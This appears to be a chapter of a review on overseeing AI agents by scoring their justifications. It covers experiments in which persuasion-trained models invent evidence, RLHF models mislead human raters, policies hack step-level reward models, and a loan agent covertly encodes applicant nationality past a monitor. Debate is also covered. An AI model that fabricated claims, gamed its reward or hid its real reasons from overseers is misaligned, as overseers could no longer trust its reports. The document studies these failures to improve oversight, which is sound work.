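Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained language models to persuade and recorded which methods they came to use. They took 1,221 cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, tried between 1674 and 1913. One model, the sender, played the prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence. Another, the receiver, played the judge and saw only what the prosecutor chose to present. After each of three messages, the receiver reported its probability $\mu$ that the defendant was guilty. The reward for a game was

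$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the receiver's initial belief, $\mu_3$ its belief after the third message, and $r_f$ a small bonus for correct formatting. The reward contained nothing for honesty, although the sender's instructions told it to be honest about what it presented.

The senders, acting as prosecutors, were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and the receiver was the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. A neutral receiver started at a 50% probability of guilt, while a stubborn one started at 10% and was told to demand overwhelming and corroborated evidence. After 100 training steps, the average shift in the stubborn receiver's belief had risen from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller sender and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. The largest possible shift was 0.9, so the trained senders almost always persuaded the stubborn receiver.

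An AI auditor checked each game for 42 methods of persuasion, 11 of which the team counted as misaligned. Some distort the facts, for example by inventing or misrepresenting evidence. Others put improper pressure on the receiver, for example by dictating what it should believe. Training increased the number of different misaligned methods per game by more than 25%. Against the stubborn receiver, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. In a separate check of 30 games, human annotators agreed with 95% of the auditor's verdicts about misaligned methods.

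One trained prosecutor, arguing that two men had stolen a sailor's bag of clothes, cited a handwritten note and a surveillance video from a pub, neither of which was in the evidence. It also claimed the bag had been hidden in a room only one defendant could enter, though a constable had testified that the key was on the outside of the door.

Senders made up more information when trained against stubborn receivers than against neutral ones. By the end of training, the smaller sender gave false information in 73% of games against a neutral receiver and in nearly all games against a stubborn one. This matters for the scheme because the obvious response to persuasive agents is to make the overseer stricter. In JUPE, telling judges to be conservative helped them reject wrong answers from a writer that wasn't learning, but an agent in training can respond to a stricter overseer by inventing the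 corroboration the overseer demands.

Wei and colleagues examined 8,800 games and measured how strongly each method was associated with a larger shift in belief, after allowing for differences between cases and set-ups. False information, misrepresentation and dictating the receiver's belief were among the methods most strongly associated with success, but logical argument was also associated with it. The reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest success, so training could favour whichever was easier to find.

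The models trained on the courtroom task also invented more when playing a seller trying to get a buyer to view a house, or a nutritionist advising a patient, although they had never trained on either task.

Three features of the experiment make it harsher than the scheme. The prosecutor had to argue for guilt in every case, but an agent that can't honestly defend an action may propose another. The reward depended only on what the receiver believed, whereas an overseer is trying to estimate an action's real value. And the receiver was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was "always true", so it had no reason to look for invented evidence and no way to detect it. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what training does when an overseer trusts an agent's factual claims, and weaker evidence of what it does when the overseer checks some of them.

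### Whether the agent knows it is inventing

An overseer could try to catch invented claims by asking the agent whether they are true. Wei and colleagues tested a similar check on 100 invented claims from each sender at each of three points in training (the start, step 50 and step 100). They asked versions of the same sender from all three points whether each claim was true. In one condition, the model read the case and the evidence. In another, it was returned to the point in the trial just before the claim, and a judge required it to answer truthfully.

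Inventions from later in training were easier to recognise, but later versions of the model were worse at recognising the same set of inventions. All versions were worse at this in the middle of the trial than outside it. Wei and colleagues conclude that the inventions come partly from deception and partly from hallucination, where the model fails to notice that the evidence doesn't support its claim.

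The test can't fully separate these. A model that has learned to press for a conviction might vouch for a false claim because it is sticking to its case, which would look the same as an honest mistake. In either case, the agent's assurance that a claim is true is worth less to the overseer after persuasion training than before, and least of all while the agent is still arguing for its proposal.

### What reduced the inventing

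Wei and colleagues first tried telling the sender which methods were allowed and which were forbidden, and training it on examples of clean persuasion. Both initially reduced its use of misaligned methods, by up to 45% for the best combination, but the effect faded once training began to reward the sender for being believed. In some games, the model recognized in its reasoning that a method was forbidden, then used it in its argument anyway.

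Teaching the sender to tell real evidence from invented evidence also did little to change its behaviour. It became almost perfect at this, but used misaligned methods about as often as before.

Penalties worked better. The team subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned method the auditor found, so a forbidden method increased the reward only if it raised the receiver's belief by more than 0.3 or the auditor missed it. After 200 steps, the number of misaligned methods per game had fallen by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger. The reductions were 72% and 61% when the team first trained the senders on clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini.

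The penalties also made the senders less persuasive. Without the clean examples, the shift in belief grew by only 27% and 26% over training, compared with about 76% and 132% in training with no penalties and a plainer prompt. A designer would want some of that loss, since part of the earlier success came from invented evidence.

Most of the improvement came from reducing the use of pressure, while distortions of fact were harder to remove. An overseer of unfamiliar actions needs more help with the distortions, because they can see pressure but may have no way to spot a false rate of warming. The auditor could find inventions because it had the complete list of evidence. It was the same model as the receiver, whose belief had risen as the inventions multiplied, so having the list and instructions to use it made a large difference. The cold-store manager has no such list for a plan nobody has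 tried. If the manager penalised only the false claims they caught, training would favour those they missed, a danger Farquhar and colleagues compare to weak antibiotics.

### Training on human approval

The best-known earlier experiment let the agent choose its answer as well as argue for it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward usually comes from a second model that imitates human ratings. In one task, the agent answered a question about a long story by picking one of two options and arguing for it. In the other, it wrote a program, and the reward depended on whether the program passed two simple tests, which stood in for the tests people tend to write.

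People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each answer, with the story in front of them, or ten minutes for each program. The reward model that scored the answers during training was either one built for this task or a general one built from users' preferences between chatbots.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs people accepted, before and after |
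|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, but the accuracy of the outputs barely improved. People used the full three minutes on answers both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they did not become careless.

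Training removed clues from the model's arguments that people had relied on. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. It had always invented evidence, but people now found its inventions, including made-up statistics, more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test the evaluators wrote. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, contradictions had helped people reject wrong answers, and these results suggest that training can remove such contradictions.

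*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in the question-answering experiment's code. The reward model was never given the story, so it could score an argument only on whether it sounded right. The agent was given just the beginning of the story, which in about 86 to 88% of cases was too little to determine the answer. It therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly and could learn only to sound convincing. When the original training was rerun, the agent gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

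They then gave both models the full story, used a newer language model, and made some smaller changes. During training, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose too. They tested only the general reward model and did not repeat the human evaluation.

It is less clear which change was responsible. When Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but again withheld most of the story, accuracy stayed near chance, so the full story explains most of the gain. But accuracy no longer fell as it had in the original set-up, so even without the full story, reward hacking had disappeared by their definition, which requires reward to rise while accuracy falls. That definition would not count a model that became more convincing without becoming less accurate.

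The criticism is weaker for the programs. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have pushed the agent towards dense code, but Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that training.

Wen's team defend their design in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They write that popular training software often cuts texts short. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long document.

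This defence makes the experiment relevant to unfamiliar actions, where the overseer often can't check the agent's claims. The experiment is still not good evidence about ordinary RLHF, where a developer would try to give both models the information they need. Together, the original and repaired versions are a fair test of whether persuading is easier than being right. The agent learned to persuade when it couldn't find the answer and the judge couldn't recognise it, but was rewarded for being right when both could read the story. Similarly, a model that Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

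### Training the judge against misleading explanations

A designer can also train the judge while the agent is learning to persuade it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A large language model, the prover, writes solutions meant to convince a much smaller model, the verifier. The prover tries to write correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its sneaky role, and the verifier learns to tell them apart. Training alternates between the two models, and each new verifier learns from the solutions that fooled earlier ones.

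Let $v$ be the verifier's score for a solution, and let $q$ be 1 if the solution suits the prover's role and 0 if it doesn't. In the theoretical version of the game, the prover's reward $r(v, q)$ satisfies two conditions:

$$r(v_1, 1) > r(v_2, 0) \ \text{ for all } v_1, v_2, \qquad r(v_1, 1) > r(v_2, 1) \ \text{ whenever } v_1 > v_2.$$

A helpful prover therefore always earns more for a correct solution than for an incorrect one, no matter how convincing the incorrect one is. It also earns more for correct solutions that are more convincing. This is the main difference from the scheme, where the agent's only reward is the overseer's score, so a convincing falsehood can earn the full reward.

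The aim is a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and rejects every incorrect one a sneaky prover could write. Kirchner and colleagues prove that when the verifier commits to its strategy first, the game has a stable outcome if and only if such a verifier and prover exist. The proof assumes that provers can produce any solution, and it does not guarantee that training real models will reach that outcome.

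In practice, the verifiers did become harder to fool. The team attacked them with new provers, including some rewarded only for convincing the verifier, whether or not the solution was correct. This is close to rewarding an agent for its justification alone. The team counted an attack as successful once fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable until the fourth round. After the initial round, no attack on verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size succeeded within 8,000 training steps.

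Training became unstable when the verifier was ten thousand times smaller than the prover. When the two were the same size, the verifier did not become more robust, possibly because a sneaky prover can more easily imitate the mistakes of a model like itself. This is a reason for caution about using a copy of the agent as its overseer.

The results partly carried over to people. Contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. As training went on, they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly, but became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, which had shrunk from obvious blunders to single slips, such as mistranslating words into an equation. The sneaky results come from a pilot study that the team describes as potentially flawed. If they hold, this kind of training produces a better verifier and a more readable agent, but also a model that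 is better at fooling people.

Training the helpful prover to be clear also made it less accurate. A prover that the team trained only for correct answers solved more problems, but its solutions eventually became almost unintelligible. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the share of problems solved at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

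Later work has tried to improve the game. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2025) argues that the exchange between prover and verifier that Kirchner and colleagues used has important theoretical limitations. Kim and Lee divide the prover's work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites its solution so that a verifier can check it. On a test of 1,024 problems, the two models together solved 56.9%, the solver alone solved 57.0%, and a prover trained in the ordinary game solved 22.3%. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the ordinary prover may have done worse partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its proof. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

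The translator normally gets more reward for a more convincing solution, but when the solver's answer is wrong, convincing the verifier lowers its reward. An agent that has to justify its actions could be divided similarly, with one model choosing the action and another explaining it. The second model would not be rewarded for making a bad action look good. Its explanation might still be unfaithful, because the translator has to keep the solver's answer but doesn't have to report how the solver reached it. This hardly matters for a school mathematics problem, where a valid proof is enough.

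All these methods require known correct answers, both to train the verifier and to reward the provers. In school mathematics, a program can check the final answer. For the cold store, a designer could use last year's cooling plans, whose costs are now known, and have a sneaky model write convincing arguments for the ones that failed. An overseer trained on these would probably get better at noticing a false tariff or a missing risk. No such answers exist for an untried action, so the designer would have to hope that the misleading arguments for it resemble those for the old plans.

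## Comparison with process supervision

Process supervision trains a language model by rewarding the individual steps of its reasoning, whereas outcome supervision rewards only the final answer. Process supervision resembles asking an agent to justify its actions, because under both methods the agent's reward depends on reasoning that someone else has read. But a reasoning step is part of the solution, while a justification is an argument about an action, so success with one method is only indirect evidence for the other.

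### Two ideas with one name

In work on mathematics, process supervision means giving a model feedback on every step of a solution. Byrnes's essay uses nearly the same name for Karnofsky's proposal to score an agent's steps without looking at their results. That proposal became MONA. The two ideas have a common source. Shah recalls getting the idea behind MONA from Christiano, partly through Jonathan Uesato, who led the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision in mathematics.

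*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared language models trained with feedback on their reasoning steps and on their final answers, using primary-school word problems. The two methods produced correct final answers about equally often. With a reward model choosing among 96 attempts, a model trained on final answers got 16.6% of problems wrong, and one trained to imitate human solutions got 14.8% wrong. The difference in reasoning was larger. Among solutions that reached the right answer, 12.4% contained a wrong step when the model had learned from final answers alone, compared with 3.8% for the best model trained with step rewards. These estimates are rough because they rest on 200 problems per model and the raters often disagreed. The 12.4% falls to 2.1% if a solution counts as flawed only when both raters found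 an error, and rises to 22.8% if one rater is enough.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) made a similar comparison at OpenAI with harder problems and far more feedback. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or doubtful. A reward model trained on these labels then picked the best of many solutions to each of 500 test problems, and 78.2% of its picks were correct. On recent science and mathematics exams, 72.9% of its picks were correct, against 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models were trained on different data, but step labels also gave better results in a controlled comparison between smaller models.

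Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the model that wrote the solutions against either reward model, so it had no chance to learn what a reward model would overlook. The experiment therefore shows that step labels produce a good reward model, but it does not test what happens when an agent is trained to score well on it.

### How step rewards differ from scored justifications

| | Step rewards in mathematics | Justified approval under MONA |
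|---|---|---|
| What earns the reward | A correct step | An action the overseer expects to pay off |
| Does the scorer see outcomes? | Often, through an answer key or sampled continuations | Never the outcome of the action it is scoring |
| Does reward pass between steps? | Depends on the training algorithm | No |
| What text does the scorer read? | The work itself | An argument about the work |

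Uesato and colleagues' step-level reward model estimates whether the solution is correct so far, so an agent that maximises the model's score learns mainly to avoid mistakes. But a step can be correct without being useful. An agent managing a cold store could propose rereading the thermometer every minute without making a mistake, but this would not lower the electricity bill. The approver therefore has to judge whether an action makes progress, which requires forecasting its effects.

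When annotators marked mathematics for Uesato and colleagues, they also had a correct solution to compare with the model's. The overseer lacks this advantage because nobody has a correct solution for an unfamiliar action.

Whether reward passes between steps matters most for safety. In their main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues gave the ordinary agent and the MONA agent the same step rewards, and the ordinary agent still learned to hack. MONA's protection therefore comes from keeping later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps, not from the step rewards themselves. Some process supervision in mathematics also separates rewards this way. One of Uesato and colleagues' methods treats each step as its own episode. The model generates 96 candidates for the next step, the reward model selects one, and training teaches the model to imitate the selected steps.

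In mathematics, the steps a model writes down are largely the work itself, so a model that correctly writes 5x = 6x − 14 has solved part of the problem. An agent's justification is separate from the action it proposes. The cold-store agent could correctly write that electricity is cheap at night and still submit temperature settings that thaw the food. A designer could treat each claim in a justification as a step and score it separately. This would catch a false claim about the rate of warming, but the overseer would still have to judge whether the claims together show that the action is good.

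### Step-level reward models in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent progress in reasoning models has come from rewarding correct final answers, with step-level reward models playing a secondary role. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains why researchers still want step-level reward models. Algorithms that reinforce above-average attempts learn nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails, because all the attempts score the same. A step-level score can still distinguish an attempt that went wrong at the end from one that went wrong at the start.

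Step labels from people are expensive, so many developers generate them automatically. One common method has a model complete an unfinished solution many times and scores the last step before the completions by how often they reach the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues rule out such labels for MONA because they depend on outcomes. This dependence does little harm when the answer key is reliable, but if the measure of success is flawed, a step that sets up a trick will get a high score because the completions go on to use the trick.

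Gan and colleagues combine a small set of human step labels with a larger set of final results. Earlier reward models often treated everything after the first error as wrong, although current models can notice a mistake and correct it. Gan and colleagues' model estimates two probabilities for each step: $\alpha_t$, that the step breaks a valid argument, and $\beta_t$, that it repairs a broken one. If $p_{t-1}$ is the probability that the argument was valid before the step, the probability afterwards is

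$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t.$$

If an argument is 90% likely to be valid, and the next step has a 10% chance of breaking a valid argument and a 50% chance of repairing an invalid one, the argument is then 86% likely to be valid. The method improved results by 5.6% on average over an established step-level reward model from the Qwen family when it guided a search for solutions, and by 2.1% when it served as a reward in training. An overseer of agents also needs to recognise repairs. In Shah's restaurant example, the agent that clicked "Menu" by mistake should get a good score for going back.

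*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts why the Chinese company DeepSeek abandoned step-level reward models early in its work on R1, a reasoning model it released in 2025. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a given step was correct. It also reported that a learned step reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and that fixing this requires retraining. The first two difficulties are worse for actions. A designer can at least divide a proof into lines, but a ten-week cooling plan has no natural divisions.

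The word "inevitably" may be too strong. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a model trained with a step-level reward model as its judge did better on competition mathematics than one trained with the correct answers. But the researchers first had to block several tricks. In one, the model appended an unrelated problem it had already solved, and the judge gave full marks for that solution. Accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero while the training reward reached its maximum.

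### Gaming the steps

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, measured how far step scores and correctness can diverge. They trained a small language model on problems from the AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, using only a step-level reward model for reward. With the Skywork reward model, the score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With a Qwen reward model, the score reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to answer every problem with a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step, which scored well because it contained no mathematical error.

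The Skywork-trained model wrote elaborate solutions that were wrong. To find out how much of its gain in score came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had another model reword the solutions without changing the mathematics. On problems from the following year's competition, training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. About 43% of the gain therefore depended on wording. The rest remained after rewording, but the low accuracy in training suggests that little of it came from correct reasoning.

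The small model could initially solve almost none of these problems, so it had little to gain from honest effort. The same was true of the agent in Wen and colleagues' original question-answering experiment, which could not see enough of the story to answer. The result is a reason for caution about tasks beyond the agent's ability, but it does not show that step rewards fail on tasks the agent can learn. An overseer often can't tell whether an unfamiliar action belongs to a task the agent can learn or one beyond its ability.

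Testing the judge in advance gave poor warning of the failure. Tiwari and colleagues also searched for strings of text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. A string of 100 tokens, the word fragments that models read, raised the smaller Skywork model's average score from 0.24 to 0.95. The Qwen model resisted this attack completely, but it gave full marks to an empty sentence once an agent trained against it. A manager who tests a new overseer on a set of misleading justifications may learn only that it withstands those.

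How a model can exploit step scoring depends on how the designer combines the scores. The Qwen model's score for a solution was the score of its worst step, so adding a step could lower the score but never raise it, which favours saying as little as possible. *ScalePRM* reports that a model rewarded partly on its average step score split simple operations into many tiny steps, nearly all of them correct. When the reward for each correct step was divided by the number of steps, the model put its whole solution into one step.

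Agents would have the same incentives to game the scoring of justifications. If the manager scores a justification by its weakest claim, the agent benefits from claiming little. If the manager scores it by the share of claims that prove true, the agent can pad it with facts nobody disputes, such as the floor area of the warehouse. The manager has to judge how much each claim changes the forecast, and should give no credit for true claims that don't change it.

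Comparing the agent's reasons with a person's does not remove the problem. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model learning to criticise answers was rewarded for making the same points as human critics. When the reward counted how many of the human points it covered, the model produced far too many criticisms. A stricter measure worked for a while, but late in training the model began repeating the same criticism, and the reward for its reasons rose while the reward for its verdicts fell. The researchers then had the scorer check for repetition first. For an unfamiliar action, there may be no human reasons to compare with.

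### Sound arguments and faithful explanations

The reasons an agent gives, in step-by-step working or in a justification, can be sound but not faithful, or the reverse. They are sound if the premises are true and support the conclusion, and faithful if they are the considerations that actually produced the decision. Readers of both kinds of text are tempted to assume that the reasons they see are faithful.

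Suppose training has penalised the cold-store agent for every fault alarm, and compressors that are switched off raise no alarms. The agent proposes the afternoon shutdown to avoid alarms but justifies it by citing the electricity tariff. The justification is unfaithful, but if the argument is sound, the plan will still save money, and the manager loses nothing by approving it today. However, the manager would be wrong to expect the agent to propose shutdowns only when electricity is expensive. If the tariff changed, the agent might propose a shutdown that saves nothing and look for another argument to support it.

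Suppose the agent chose the plan to save money and all its figures are true, but it doesn't mention that it knows food near the loading doors will thaw. If nothing in its training made it care about thawed food, the saving may really have been its only reason, in which case the explanation is faithful. It is still a bad basis for approval. It shows that the bill will fall, but that justifies approving the plan only if nothing else about the plan matters much, and the thawed food does.

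If the premises of a mathematical proof are true and each step follows, no further fact can overturn the conclusion, so it doesn't matter what the author left out or why the author wrote it. This makes mathematics unusually well suited to rewarding visible reasoning. In contrast, one more fact can overturn most arguments for taking an action, and the agent may be the only one who knows that fact.

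Soundness is enough for approval when the justification covers every way the action could turn out badly and nothing later depends on the agent's motive. A computer-checked proof meets both conditions. A one-hour trial shutdown with a sensor near the doors comes close, because the possible harm is small whatever the agent left out. The overseer also needs faithfulness if it uses the agent's reasons to predict the agent's behavior in other cases, if the agent will make further choices after approval, or if a rule forbids certain grounds for a decision, as anti-discrimination law does. A bank that rejects an applicant because of nationality breaks such a rule even if the applicant's income would have justified the rejection.

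### The informed oversight problem

Christiano's informed oversight problem is that an overseer can reward an agent correctly only if it can work out everything the agent knows about how good its action is. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a page from a wiki on AI alignment, states the problem more formally. An overseer $B$ wants actions that do well by its own standard $U$, and it rewards an agent $A$ with a score $B(y)$ for an action $y$. From the agent's point of view, maximising the score amounts to maximising $U(y)$ only if $B(y)$ is as good an estimate of $U(y)$ as the agent could make itself. Even an overseer more intelligent than the agent may not meet this condition, because the agent may have had thoughts while choosing the action that the overseer never had.

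Christiano gives an example of plagiarism in which an agent writes a critical essay using a library so large that its overseer can look at only a small part of it. If the agent copied a passage, it knows which book the passage came from. Even if the overseer is a better critic than the agent, it will reward the copy as original work unless it happens to open that book.

A justification solves some problems of this kind. Arbital describes an agent that fills in part of a Sudoku puzzle. The overseer can't tell whether this part belongs to a complete solution, but the agent can prove it by showing the rest. Originality can't be proved this way. A comment on the page points out that the source book is a short proof that work was copied, but there is no short proof that work is original. Most real decisions involve arguments on both sides, and an agent rewarded for approval will readily supply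 those in favour. It is harder to get the agent to supply those against.

One proposed remedy, which Saunders attributes to Christiano in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, is to reward informative explanations by adding a bonus to the overseer's score. Saunders objects that this fails whenever a good explanation would lower the score. If admitting to plagiarism lowers the score by 0.8 and earns a bonus of 0.3, the agent scores higher by keeping quiet. According to the Arbital comment, an agent that also chooses the action may pick one because it offers a lot to explain.

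Saunders proposed a different remedy in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*. The overseer checks the essay against a few books chosen at random and sets the penalty for copying in inverse proportion to the chance of catching it. If undetected copying earns a reward $R$, the chance of detection is $p$, and the penalty is $R/p$, then the expected reward for copying is

$$(1-p)R - p\cdot\frac{R}{p} = -pR,$$

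which is always negative. An overseer with one chance in a thousand of opening the right book would need a penalty a thousand times the reward.

This works only if the agent understands the rule or trains long enough to experience the penalty, and few training runs could rely on a penalty that occurs once in a thousand copied essays. Saunders also notes that the penalty makes an honest agent cautious. An agent that can't read the whole library might accidentally write something that resembles an existing book. This risk is greater when writing about Shakespeare than about an obscure blog post, so the agent will choose the blog post even when an essay on Shakespeare would be more valuable.

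Saunders suggests that the same penalty could apply to explanations, so that the agent loses reward if another explanation would make its action look worse. For the cold store, an engineer could check a random sample of justifications before approval for harms the agent left out. This would reward the agent for mentioning the thawing food, but it would also punish the agent for leaving out harms it didn't know about and objections that sound damaging but are false. The penalty, however large, would work only if the engineer had a real chance of finding the omission.

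### The Loan Applications experiment

In Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment, the ordinary agent learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries. The summary is part of the work because the agent decides from it alone. The monitor's penalty for mentioning nationality serves as a step reward. The applicant's cash flow (whether income exceeds expenses) matches the correct decision only 70% of the time, so an agent that ignores nationality can't do much better than that.

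The team trained agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA, using five random seeds for each. The MONA agents made about as many correct decisions as an agent can without using nationality, and the ordinary agents made more. The monitor's penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1 for both kinds of agent, so the penalties did not reveal that they were deciding on different grounds.

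To test whether nationality caused the decisions, the team changed the nationality in each application and kept everything else the same, including the decision that counted as correct. The ordinary agents scored much worse than before, so their decisions depended on nationality, while the MONA agents scored about the same.

Farquhar and colleagues later found evidence against the obvious explanation, that the penalty taught the agent to hide what it was doing. In one run they had accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the agent gained by mentioning nationality openly, yet the results were almost the same as with the penalty. The team suspects that earlier safety training had made the model so unwilling to mention nationality in a loan decision that it hardly ever did, leaving little for training to reinforce. Conveying nationality indirectly was easier to learn, even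 though saying it openly would have earned more reward.

An overseer therefore can't make explanations faithful just by not punishing honest ones. The agent may have learned long before which reasons are respectable, and may give those regardless of its actual reasons. It can do this without planning to deceive. The agent had no private space to reason in before it wrote the summary, so it could not work out in words how to conceal its reasons.

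MONA would also protect less if the agent had to justify the decision itself. The protection in this experiment came from separating the summary's reward from the decision's. An agent that proposes to reject an applicant and explains why in the same step receives a single reward for both. It could decide by nationality, cite low disposable income, and win approval from an overseer who finds the explanation reasonable.

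### Testing whether the stated reasons were the real ones

Unfaithful reasoning also appears outside this experiment. Arditi and colleagues rewarded models for using nationality in a variant of the loan task and found that the models encoded it even with no monitor present. Yanda Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models' chains of thought are often unfaithful by default. There is even less reason to expect a justification to be faithful when an agent writes it after making its choice, to win approval.

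Changing the facts and running the agent again can reveal whether its justification is faithful, which closer reading does not. Before approving the plan, the cold-store manager could rerun the agent for the same warehouse, but with electricity priced the same day and night. If the agent still proposes to switch off the compressors in the afternoon, cheap electricity at night was probably not the reason for the original plan.

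The test is limited to the factors someone thinks to change, and Farquhar and colleagues knew to change nationality because they had built the data around it. An agent may also have two good reasons for its plan, each sufficient on its own. Removing the one it stated would then leave the plan unchanged, even though that reason was real. And a capable agent might recognise an altered case as a test and answer accordingly. If the agent still plans the shutdown under a flat tariff, the manager should therefore ask what else it expects to gain, without treating its first answer as a proven lie.

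## Comparison with debate

An agent that earns its reward through approval has little reason to tell the overseer what speaks against its plan. A designer can give that job to a second AI player, the critic, and reward it for finding the flaw. Without a critic, the agent looks for the explanation $e$ that makes the overseer value its action $a$ most highly. With one, it needs an explanation that still does well after the most damaging reply $c$:

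$$\max_e V(s,a\mid e) \quad \text{becomes} \quad \max_e \min_c V(s,a\mid e,c).$$

An invented trial result can raise the first quantity, but it raises the second only if no reply would expose it. However, $V$ is only the overseer's estimate, so the critic gains from any reply that lowers it, even a false one.

### Christiano's challenger

Christiano's *Concrete approval-directed agents* already includes a player of this kind. In the few cases where a proposal from the agent, A, is up for review, a separately trained algorithm, B, may challenge it. If B stays silent, the action goes ahead and B gets nothing. If B challenges, the operator and the AI assistants examine the proposal. The operator then gives A +1 or −1 for the proposal and B +1 or −1 for the challenge, and the system discards the proposal and asks A for a new one. A gets a score only after a challenge, so it learns to propose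 actions that would score well if challenged.

These payments determine how suspicious B has to be. If B thinks the operator will uphold a challenge with probability $q$, challenging is worth

$$q - (1-q) = 2q - 1,$$

which beats silence only if $q$ is above one half. B would therefore let a cooling plan pass if it saw a 30% chance that the operator would find a serious fault. A designer who paid $R$ for an upheld challenge, and still charged 1 for a rejected one, would lower the threshold to $1/(1+R)$. With $R = 9$, B would challenge at anything above 10%, and the operator would have to deal with many more false alarms.

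B can only raise a challenge. The operator's assistants make the arguments, so B can't persuade the operator to reach a wrong verdict. But the operator's verdict also determines B's reward, so B benefits if the operator upholds a challenge by mistake.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) makes the challenger a full opponent. Two agents compete in a zero-sum game. Each answers a question, then they take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. For an agent that acts in the world, the paper proposes one debate per action. This suits MONA because the judge can reach a verdict before the action has any consequences. After training with these debates, the agent can act without them.

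The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, two agents that train against each other should both end up telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat whether the claim holds in a given setting as an empirical question. Both agents may give the same answer, so that neither has to lie. An agent can win by exposing a single flaw in its opponent's case, however good the other points are. This keeps debates short, because the agents follow one line of argument instead of exploring the whole tree of points and counterpoints.

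Complexity theory gives a rough idea of what the opponent adds. Suppose the judge is a fast algorithm $H$ that answers yes or no. An agent with a justification $x$ can get a yes whenever

$$\exists x.\ H(q, x),$$

which is the class NP, problems whose solutions are quick to check. With an opponent, the agent needs a justification that survives every reply $y$:

$$\exists x\, \forall y.\ H(q, x, y).$$

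If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question and the debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that includes working out who wins a long board game. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy, because the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge that never errs.

Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. That figure dropped to 74.4% if the liar didn't have to commit to a false digit in advance, which is a reason to make the agent commit to its justification before the critic replies. The players could choose misleading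 pixels but could not fake them. Irving and colleagues consider this essential, and note that people can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden.

### A round in the cold store

Suppose the cold-store agent submits its plan for the afternoon shutdown and claims that no food will get warmer than −19 °C. The critic replies that when the compressors failed one afternoon last August, the temperature by the loading doors rose five degrees in two hours. The agent answers that the doors were open for a delivery that day and that no lorries come between one and six. The critic points to a standing order that is loaded every Friday at three. The manager now has to check one line of the delivery schedule instead of a forecast for the whole summer. If the critic is right, the manager can approve the plan for every day but Friday.

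The agent might have mentioned the doors in its justification, but only the critic had something to gain by mentioning the Friday lorry. If the critic had invented the August failure, the agent could have referred the manager to the logs. But if the agent says it tested the plan last night with a sensor that only it can read, the critic can do no more than express doubt, and the manager is in the same position as the people arguing about a hidden coin.

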